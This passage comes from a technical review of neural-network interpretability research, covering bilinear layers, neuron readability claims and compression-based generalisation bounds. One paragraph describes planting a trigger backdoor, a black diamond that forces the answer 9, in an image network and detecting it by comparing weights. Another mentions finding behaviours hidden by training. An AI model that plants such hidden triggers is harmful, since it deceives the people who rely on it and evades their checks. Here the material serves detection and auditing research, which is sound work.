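Researchers have also removed normalisation from transformers at the end of training. They replace each normalisation layer with a linear transformation that initially approximates it. For example, if the typical standard deviation is 2, the replacement always divides by 2. They then train the model a little further so it can adjust. Afterwards, a component's direct contribution to the next layer no longer depends on the size of the other components' outputs, and the layer's input can be split exactly into a sum of these contributions.

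The extra training changes the other weights too, and they may take over whatever normalisation was doing. A similar loss before and after can't rule this out, because very different networks can perform equally well, as they did in Jermyn and colleagues' experiments. To apply an explanation of the altered model to the original, researchers would have to check that the same components do the same job in both.

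### Bilinear layers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, removed the activation function itself. Many current language models use gated MLP blocks, which compute two lists of numbers, Wx and Vx, pass one through an activation function, and multiply the lists entry by entry. In a bilinear layer, the activation function is missing, so neuron a computes

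(w_a · x)(v_a · x)

where w_a and v_a are its two sets of incoming weights. The multiplication keeps the layer nonlinear.

Now choose an output, such as the score for the digit 5, and let u_a be the weight from neuron a to that output. The output is

y = Σ_a u_a (w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀQx

with

Q = ½ Σ_a u_a (w_a v_aᵀ + v_a w_aᵀ)

Each entry of Q says how strongly a pair of inputs acts together on the output. Because Q is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors e_i of length 1, with real eigenvalues λ_i, and the output becomes

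y = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

This is exactly the same function, but the terms no longer interact. Each term measures how well the input matches a single pattern, squares the result, and adds or subtracts it. Researchers can calculate the patterns from the weights without running any data through the network.

For example, a neuron that computes x₁x₂ has the eigenvalues ½ and −½:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

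The two terms cancel if only one input is active, and the result is 1 if both inputs equal 1. One positive and one negative eigenvalue can therefore act together as an AND gate.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this type in a small language model trained on children's stories. It favours positive words when a negation such as "not" coincides with features that would otherwise favour negative words. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, and their terms alone correlated with the full output at 0.66. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

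For each handwritten digit, only a few eigenvalues were large. Their patterns looked like pen strokes, and keeping only a handful of them reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading patterns of networks trained from different random starts had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, on a scale where 1 is identical. In networks trained without added noise, some patterns depended on odd pixels at the edge of the image. The researchers used this dependence to design edge patterns that made the network misclassify digits, again working only from the weights.

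Weight decay removed many of the small eigenvalues, as one might expect from the theory of low-rank products, so fewer patterns mattered. Adding noise to the training images made individual patterns cleaner but increased the number of important ones.

The change costs little. In a six-layer model, Pearce and colleagues measured these losses:

| | Bilinear | ReLU gate | Swish gate (the usual choice) |
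|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The model with the usual gate needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. The researchers also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing its activation function during 400 million tokens of further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the activation function and was trained for just as long.

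The algebra can be applied only to a chosen output, and choosing one is easy only in shallow networks. In deeper ones, Pearce and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many features that are rarely active. Training these autoencoders 16 times as long raised the average correlation between the features and their two-pattern approximations from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoders' own error hardly changed. How simple the layer looks therefore depends heavily on the autoencoder, which in turn depends on data.

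Depth also makes bilinear models harder to explain. One bilinear layer computes products of two inputs, two stacked layers compute products of up to four, and 12 layers compute products of up to 4,096, even without attention. The eigenvectors describe only one layer at a time. Pearce and colleagues did not test whether making MLP blocks easier to explain makes attention, or the interaction between layers, harder to explain.

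### Expert layers

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a gate that selects a few of them for each token. Language model developers use these layers to save computing power. These layers could also make explanations shorter, because only the selected experts process a given token.

One recent design shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its activation function, so after the gate selects the experts, the layer only multiplies and adds. When these layers replaced every MLP block in a transformer, the altered models predicted text better than unaltered ones with the same computing power, at every budget tested. In a small case study, researchers could analyse the layers directly, without first training a simpler replacement. They found clusters of neurons with related meanings, and interventions showed that the neurons played a part in recalling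 facts.

The nonlinear part of the computation is now in the gate. If a gate selects 10 neurons out of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible selections, each giving a different linear function. The layer is easy to explain for one token, but a general explanation must also cover which tokens lead to which selections. Testing the selected neurons can't measure how hard it is to explain the selection.

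### Image networks that produce their own heatmaps

B-cos networks, a design for images, make a similar trade. An ordinary neuron responds to the product w · x, which can be large just because the input is large. A B-cos neuron also depends on the angle between the weights and the input:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w · x), with w of length 1

With B = 2, an input of length 1 gives an output of 0.81 if its cosine with the weights is 0.9, but only 0.01 if the cosine is 0.1. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns they detect.

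For any given image, the factor in front of w · x is a number, so each layer acts as a matrix. Multiplying these matrices turns the network into a single linear function, which gives the exact contribution of each pixel to the answer. But the matrices change with the image, so each explanation covers only one image. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which similarly rewrites an entire ordinary transformer as one large operator that depends on the input. The survey ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods.

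Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, have a related aim but constrain how layers connect. Ordinary convolutional layers can shuffle features, so that the tenth channel means something different in each layer. Their network limits how much each layer can change:

X_L = ReLU((1 − 1/L) X_(L−1) + (1/L) tanh(F(X_(L−1))))

X_L is the output of layer L, and F is an ordinary block of convolutions. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, layer 10 can change the value at any position by at most 0.1. The last step assigns a fixed group of channels to each class and averages each group to get that class's score.

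This means the final channels can be read directly as heatmaps. Farvardin and Chapman proved that the average of a class's group of channels equals the output of Grad-CAM, a standard method that weights channels by their gradients. Averaging gives every channel in the group the same gradient and all other channels a gradient of zero. For a picture of a stork, the early layers also respond to the grass behind the bird, and the later layers suppress that response.

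Farvardin and Chapman report good accuracy on three image datasets compared with two standard networks. They tested the heatmaps by removing pixels, and found them useful but worse than those from slower methods that cover parts of the image thousands of times. The proof therefore doesn't make the heatmaps better than Grad-CAM's. It also doesn't simplify F, which still performs most of the network's computation, so a heatmap can show that the network used the stork's beak but not how it recognised the beak.

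### Comparing whole networks

Bilinear layers allow a more thorough check, because the same algebra can cover an entire network if attention is also made of products. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes language models with 500 million parameters whose attention and MLP blocks are both built this way. They needed about 4% more batches of data than ordinary models to reach the same loss. The post also gives a personal estimate that allows for flaws in the comparison, ranging from 15% worse to 10% better than ordinary models.

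Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use such networks to measure whether two models compute the same function. For two single-layer functions xᵀAx and xᵀBx, with A and B symmetric, the average product of their outputs over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution is

⟨A, B⟩ = tr(A) tr(B) + 2 tr(AB)

and their similarity is

⟨A, B⟩ / √(⟨A, A⟩⟨B, B⟩)

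For deeper networks, the method works through the layers one by one, without writing out the enormous polynomial. Swapping neurons or moving a computation to another layer does not change the similarity as long as the function stays the same. A similarity of 1 means the two functions are identical up to a positive factor.

Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and another computes x₁x₂ + ½x₃x₄. If x₃ is zero in all the test data, their outputs are identical, so testing on those data can't distinguish them. Their similarity calculated from the weights is 0.89 rather than 1, which shows that the two functions differ.

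Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested weight comparison on a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. They trained an image network to read house numbers, then taught it to answer 9 whenever a small black diamond appeared. Comparing outputs on clean images did not reveal the change, but comparing weights revealed it and traced it to the output for 9.

The same test could show whether a simplified version of a network has left something out, even if the missing part is spread over several layers. It doesn't measure whether the original network is simple, since two equally complicated networks can have a similarity of 1. The score also averages over random inputs that look nothing like real images, so a difference that matters in practice may barely affect it.

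## Observations of neurons in standard image and language models

Researchers designed bilinear layers and sparse weights to make networks interpretable. Engineers choose most parts of a standard network for accuracy or speed, but those choices may also affect how interpretable the network is.

### Stripes before the final layer

Many image networks apply global average pooling before the classifier. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each channel, and pooling replaces each grid with its average. The classifier therefore receives information about how strongly a feature appeared in the image, but not where. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Weight Banding* that pooling leaves a visible pattern in the weights just before it.

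Researchers took the weights connecting each neuron in the last convolutional layer to the layer below and compressed the many input channels into three, shown as red, green and blue. Nearly all the pictures for this layer have horizontal stripes, unlike those for any other part of the network. The stripes are so uniform that the researchers first suspected a bug. The stripes appear in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, three widely studied image networks, but not in AlexNet, an older network with no pooling at that point.

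A striped filter's weights differ between rows but are similar within each row. If the weights within each row were identical, a 3 × 3 filter would need only three numbers per input channel instead of nine. Petrov and colleagues think networks learn stripes to preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise discard.

To test this, they trained a simplified network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, and changed one thing at a time:

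| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotate every image by 90° | The stripes become vertical |
| Remove global average pooling | The stripes disappear |
| Average along each row only, which keeps vertical position | The stripes disappear from the last layer but are clear in the one before it |

The rotated stripes rule out a bug and show that the pattern depends on the photographs, where vertical position usually matters more than horizontal position. Without the pooling, the classifier received 7 × 7 = 49 positions for each of 512 channels, so it needed about 25 million weights instead of about 500,000, and it overfitted the training data.

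The third result surprised the researchers because a network that keeps vertical position should not need stripes anywhere if they only protect that position from pooling. The researchers also repeated the first two changes in the three standard networks. Rotation turned the stripes in all three, but VGG19 kept its stripes without the pooling. Pooling therefore seems to cause the stripes in most of these networks, though it can't be the whole explanation.

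Petrov and colleagues don't know whether banding is good or bad. The stripes encode useful information, but if the classifier could get that information another way, the channels might be able to specialise in how features relate to one another. Banding makes the weights more regular, but it doesn't show what a particular neuron detects.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Researchers who wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks started with InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. Their findings in its later layers did much to establish the idea that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. One neuron appeared to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Weight Banding*, helped produce this evidence. In October 2026, by then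 at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread it.

His main result for image models is that 99–100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer become easy to interpret after "ordinary improvements" to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. He says engineers introduced these changes to help deep layers learn. InceptionV1 predates techniques such as batch normalisation, which rescales activations and makes deep networks much easier to train. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Leiphone (雷峰网), attributes the result to modern architectures such as ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, differs from InceptionV1 in many ways, including residual connections, layer normalisation and a GELU activation function, so comparing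 the two can't show which change made the neurons easier to interpret.

Researchers often judge what a neuron detects by synthesising an image that activates it, starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the activation. Because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, these images tend to pick up whiskers and fur that have little to do with the neuron's role, according to Leiphone. Cammarata's team changed the procedure to stay closer to the way real images activate the neuron. They also looked at what suppresses each neuron most strongly.

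On this interpretation, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays from fireboats activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. "V shapes" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it covers images with neither and lets us predict what should suppress the neuron.

Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 and presented as their only example of superposition in that network. A car detector fed into several neurons that seemed to detect dogs, and they concluded that the network was storing the car signal in those neurons for later layers to recover. He now says that no later neuron recovers it. According to Leiphone, new ablation experiments suggest that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, a property that later layers use to recognise both cars and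 dogs.

The jump from almost no readable neurons to 99–100% thus combines better architecture with better tools. Leiphone reports that the new tools alone made the original InceptionV1 considerably more readable. But when Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, so architecture probably matters as well. To measure each effect separately, researchers would have to apply both sets of tools to both networks and judge all four sets of neurons by one rule, preferably without knowing which network each neuron came from. In the study of softmax linear units, researchers judged neurons blind and by a fixed rule, but they later doubted what their scores measured.

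### Ten neurons instead of 480

If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, a network with far too few neurons should show this most clearly. Leiphone describes an experiment in which Cammarata reduced InceptionV1's early layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He chose this layer because the network has no residual connections that would let information bypass it.

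All ten neurons were readable, but each covered a wider range of features. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for circles replaced a range of more specialised ones. Cammarata found the same pattern when he trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

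This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons always produces arbitrary mixtures, but it is weaker evidence against superposition in general. Curves at neighbouring angles resemble each other, so a single broad detector keeps much of the useful information. In the toy models of superposition, features shared dimensions only when they were rarely active, whereas basic shapes such as curves occur somewhere in almost every photograph. A layer with too few neurons for its features would be a harder test if those features were rare and had nothing in common.

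Leiphone also reports that features that sparse autoencoders extracted from the network responded to a range of inputs several times as wide as that of the original neurons. Cammarata takes this as a sign that the autoencoders create some of the complexity they are supposed to remove. But sparse autoencoders trained on InceptionV1's early layers have revealed curve detectors that fill gaps between the ones found in individual neurons, so autoencoder features are not always worse than neurons.

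### Neurons that branch out

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization to explain why some neurons respond to things that look unrelated. During training, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then extends to related patterns, and can extend from those to others. In a language model, he found a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", later detected "diy", and finally detected "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that the network had combined two unrelated patterns.

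Researchers can check such a history against versions of the network saved during training. Without them, the explanation risks being too flexible. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. With that many steps allowed, a determined researcher could probably connect almost any two images. A convincing test would use an early version of the neuron to predict what it will respond to next, or show that equally long searches fail to connect the images that activate an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

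Cammarata argues that a neuron's branches are not arbitrary, but a neuron can still have several of them. Even if every branch developed for a sensible reason, the finished neuron may take longer to describe than the function it first learned.

### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

For language models, Cammarata mainly relies on Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its MLP blocks use a Swish gate, so a neuron's activation is

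SiLU(w · x) × (v · x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

SiLU is another name for Swish, and w and v are the neuron's two sets of incoming weights. If w · x is 4 and v · x is 2, the activation is about 7.9. Changing v · x to −2 makes the activation about −7.9. If w · x is −4, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation has a magnitude of only about 0.14 for either value of v · x. A neuron can therefore have large positive or large negative activations, and different kinds of text can produce each.

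In preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand another 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles had one main role, and a neuron's positive and negative poles were independent, both poles would have one main role in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons would have two roles each, unless the two roles were opposites of some kind, as with V shapes and round shapes.

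The estimate is still far above earlier ones. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. That year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models got larger, the tools improved and the question changed between those studies and his estimate, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the jump from 1.7% to 90%.

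Cammarata acknowledges how much the number depends on his choices. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the Titanic and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Another responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people around him. Either neuron could count as having one role, or several under a stricter standard. The automated tools also make mistakes. Some passages seemed unrelated to the Titanic because the tool processed only earlier words and missed that the next word was "boat".

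When he considered only strong activations in the neurons he had studied most closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and included one because early readers wanted a rough idea of the scale.

### How much strong activations explain

In November, a team including Cammarata published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a more systematic study of another model, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team ranked the activations of expert neurons by strength and set the weakest 92.2% to zero each time the model processed text. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

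If the intact model's loss were 2.0, a 2.9% rise would add 0.058, and the probability the model gives to the correct next token would fall by about 5.6% on (geometric) average. This is a small drop after removing over nine-tenths of the activations, although an average can obscure larger drops on a few difficult tokens. An explanation of the remaining 7.8% would therefore cover most of what the expert neurons contribute to prediction.

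Tigges and colleagues studied what the strong activations do by tracing which earlier neurons cause a neuron to fire and which later ones use its output. They grouped these small circuits into modes, so that two pieces of text belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the others. For example, one neuron mainly deals with Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important activations have only a few functions, which a short description can cover.

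They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Another model used these descriptions for three tasks:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
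- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A vague description of a neuron can do well when it is tested against random text. For example, "sport" would distinguish passages that activate a tennis neuron from most random passages, but not from passages about golf. High accuracy can also hide many false positives when a neuron seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of 10,000 passages, and its description is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. The description identifies 95 of the 100 passages where the neuron fires, but also wrongly picks out 495 others, so only about one in six of its positive predictions is right.

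The simulation is a harder test because the model has to keep running on the predicted activations. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this could be repaired. A score of 73% would then mean that the simulation repairs 0.0058. That is good for a description in plain language, but over a quarter of the repairable damage remains, and the score covers only strong activations. The researchers place most of a neuron's influence above the 97th percentile of its activations and below the 3rd. Descriptions of weaker activations are less precise.

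These results contrast with Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study, in which short rules explained almost none of the individual weights in an ordinary dense model. The two studies differ in almost every way, including model size and the kind of explanation allowed. But a neuron adds up thousands of weighted inputs, and the sum may have a clear meaning even when most of the individual weights don't.

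### Larger models use a smaller share of more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a team of independent researchers extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and asked how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

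In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about 20-fold:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
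| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share of neurons used is the right measure of how selective neurons are, but the number used matters more for explaining a particular prediction. Even a list of the neurons involved gets long. If every selection of the required size were equally likely, specifying which neurons a model uses for one token would take about 35,000 bits for the smallest Gemma 3 model and about a million for the largest.

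A relative limit on the rise in loss also becomes stricter as models improve. If a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one has a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% limit lets the small model's loss rise by 0.087 and the large one's by 0.058. This could explain part of the increase in the number of neurons, but probably not a 20-fold rise.

The team also questioned the 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the gate selects, but removed none from the shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12% for the same rise in loss, which is still sparser than any dense Gemma model.

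In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron may also look selective because the gate sends similar tokens to the same expert, so the neuron receives only one kind of token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the gate, grouped the same tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. The gate in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends much less on which token it receives, so the same explanation may not apply there.

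This evidence doesn't directly test whether each neuron has one main role. A model could use 286,000 neurons for a token, and each of them could still have a clear description. The team plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

### What a neuron responds to and what it writes

A neuron can respond to several unrelated inputs and still have a single effect. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by these outputs as well as their inputs.

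One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has a single function, making the name "John" more likely, although its inputs make it look polysemantic. An earlier automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact stored in the model usually requires changing many neurons, but the knowledge is still readable because most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

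Their work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it gives Goodfire's claim some independent support. It also shows how much depends on the definition of a neuron's job. Researchers can judge a neuron by the text that activates it, by its effect on the output or, as Tigges and colleagues do, by its role in circuits. The "John" neuron fails a strict version of the first test and passes the second. A rise in the share of readable neurons may therefore reflect a new definition. The right definition depends on the purpose of the description, so looking at more neurons can't settle it. An auditor who wants to know how a neuron will affect an answer may care only about its output, while one who wants to predict when it will fire also needs to know its inputs.

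### Readability across 835 image models

Using the same test on many models keeps the definition of interpretability consistent. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated a test that researchers had previously given to people. A participant sees images that strongly activate one unit of a network, such as a neuron or a channel, and images that weakly activate it. The participant then chooses which of two new images activates the unit more. Someone who has understood the unit should choose correctly, while guessing gives 50% accuracy.

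The automated version replaces the participant with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. For each new image q, it calculates

Δ(q) = (average similarity to the strong examples) − (average similarity to the weak examples)

The program's confidence in its choice increases with the difference between the two values of Δ. A unit's score is the average probability of choosing correctly over 20 such tasks. These scores agreed with those of human participants about as well as the noise in the human data allowed. The researchers also used the program to predict which units in two networks would be hardest and easiest, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the prediction.

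They then scored over 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost more than a billion dollars with human participants. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Accuracy accounts for no more than about 30% of the variation between models, so an accurate model can still have readable units.

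The same tendency appeared within a single training run of a ResNet-50. Its score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. This fits the finding by Belrose and colleagues that networks learn simple statistics first.

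Of the 835 models, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) was the most readable. It scored higher than ConvNeXt, an architecture that Leiphone describes as almost perfectly readable. Leiphone also reports Cammarata as saying that better-performing models are easier to interpret, but Zimmermann and colleagues found the opposite.

Part of this conflict may come from measuring different things. The average score covers most of a network's layers, while Cammarata was criticizing InceptionV1's last ones. In the 835 models, scores also tended to drop in the last tenth of the network. The test also measures visual similarity rather than whether a neuron has one job. For example, a neuron might respond to cats and cars, with half its strong examples showing each. If two cats have a similarity of 0.6, and a cat has a similarity of 0.2 to everything else, a new cat averages 0.4 against the strong examples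 and 0.2 against the weak ones. The program chooses correctly, although the neuron is polysemantic. A neuron that only detects V shapes could score worse, because its strong examples might include images as different as a fox and a fireboat.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found that units in relatively wide layers scored higher, especially in convolutional and fully connected layers. The superposition hypothesis predicts this, because a wide layer has less need to combine features, but the researchers warn that width may be related to other properties, such as a layer's position. Convolutional and fully connected layers scored slightly higher than normalisation layers. Sparse autoencoders did not systematically improve on the original units, which agrees with Cammarata's doubts about these autoencoders.

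Existing models differ in training data and many design choices at once, so comparing even 835 of them can't isolate the effect of one choice. That would require training runs like those in *Weight Banding*, changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect on the interpretability score.

### The response to Cammarata's essay

The nearly 26,000-word essay spread far beyond the field. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

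Other researchers were much less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the outlook for the field. He also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'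 Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% may be compatible, because someone could label every neuron without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that some people have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another objection concerns the text researchers use to test neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried. A description based on ordinary text may miss what a neuron does in unusual situations. If a neuron has a second function that appears once in every 10 billion tokens, a sample of a billion tokens has about a 90% chance of missing it. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside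 the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the results to carry over.

Goodfire has a financial interest in the answer because its business depends on making neural networks understandable. OpenAI has held talks with the company about a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026). This financial interest is a reason to want replications, which are possible because the Qwen models have open weights, as the study of 23 models shows.

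In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful in practice. To detect harmful text, they chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

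## Measurements of how far trained networks compress

Researchers measure how many bits a network needs by compressing it, checking that its loss has hardly risen, and counting the bits that remain. Even a good description of every neuron wouldn't give us this number. The count is only an upper limit on the bits needed, because a better method might compress the same network further. But a small enough count also limits how badly the network can do on new data.

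### Why a small file limits the error

Suppose a classifier's compressed file takes K bits, and its training set contains m independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Test error here means the expected error rate on new examples from the same source.

For one network chosen in advance, the chance that its training error is more than ε below its test error is at most e^(−2mε²). But training uses the data to choose a network, so the guarantee has to hold for every possible network at once. The proof allows each network with a K-bit file a failure probability of δ/2^K. If no valid file is the beginning of another, the values of 1/2^K add up to at most 1, so the total chance of failure is at most δ. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to δ/2^K and solving for ε gives the added term. The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the training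 data. Otherwise, one could assign the shortest file to whichever network training produced.

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.24 for a network of 10,000 bits and 0.08 for one of 1,000 bits. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, so its term is about 13.6, even though no error rate can exceed 1. Theorists call a bound vacuous if it is no better than the error rate of random guessing.

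### Training inside a random subspace

To get small enough files, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, restricted training to a small random part of the weight space:

θ = θ₀ + Pw

Here θ₀ holds the random starting weights and P is a fixed random matrix. A program can regenerate both from a seed, so the file needs to store only w. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best w had 3,500 entries, each rounded to one of seven values. Storing w takes at most 3,500 × log₂ 7, or about 9,800 bits (1.2 KB).

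The researchers compared this method with pruning, which deletes small weights and compresses the rest. They used a tighter formula than the one above, with 95% confidence:

| Dataset | Subspace: size | Subspace: error bound | Pruning: size | Pruning: error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 6.5 KB | 47.9% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 3.5 KB | 54.9% |
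| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 57.8 KB | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 50.7 KB | 99.9% |

Random guessing gives an error of 90% on the first three datasets and 99% on the last, so all four subspace bounds are somewhat informative, though loose. On CIFAR-10, training a network on 80% of the images and testing it on the rest gives a tighter bound of 16.6%. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the subspace bounds are still more useful for understanding generalisation, because testing on held-out images shows that a network generalises but not why.

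### Built-in symmetry helps when the data share it

The same experiments show how architecture affects compressibility. A convolutional network and an MLP with 500,000 weights each learned CIFAR-10, and the convolutional network compressed further and had the better bound. Scrambling the pixels of the images made the convolutional network much less compressible and its bound worse than the MLP's. Neither measure got worse for the MLP, because it had never used the arrangement of the pixels.

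A second comparison isolates the effect of symmetry more precisely, using a network with built-in symmetry under eight rotations and an ordinary network of the same type with almost as many weights (1.447 million, compared with 1.451 million). On 12,000 rotated digits, the symmetric network was more compressible and had a better bound. On ordinary upright digits, the advantage disappeared. The hard constraint thus made the learned network more compressible only when the data had the same symmetry. Finzi's 2023 thesis, *Understanding and Incorporating Mathematical Inductive Biases in Neural Networks*, includes these results and also covers networks with approximate symmetries.

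With random labels, every bound was 100%. No compression method could have done better, because 50,000 random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits (20.3 KB), and a network that reproduces them all must contain nearly that much information. For the real CIFAR-10 labels, the best network and the corrections for its mistakes took 8.6 KB in total.

Training settings mattered less than the match between architecture and data. On MNIST, the bound was 11.6% with small random batches and 11.2% when each step used the whole training set, so noisy gradients were not necessary for a compressible solution. For the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the bound was better with small batches (58.2%) than with the whole training set (61.4%). Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the whole-set runs worsened the bound to 65.8%, so a setting that favours low-rank weights doesn't always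 improve it.

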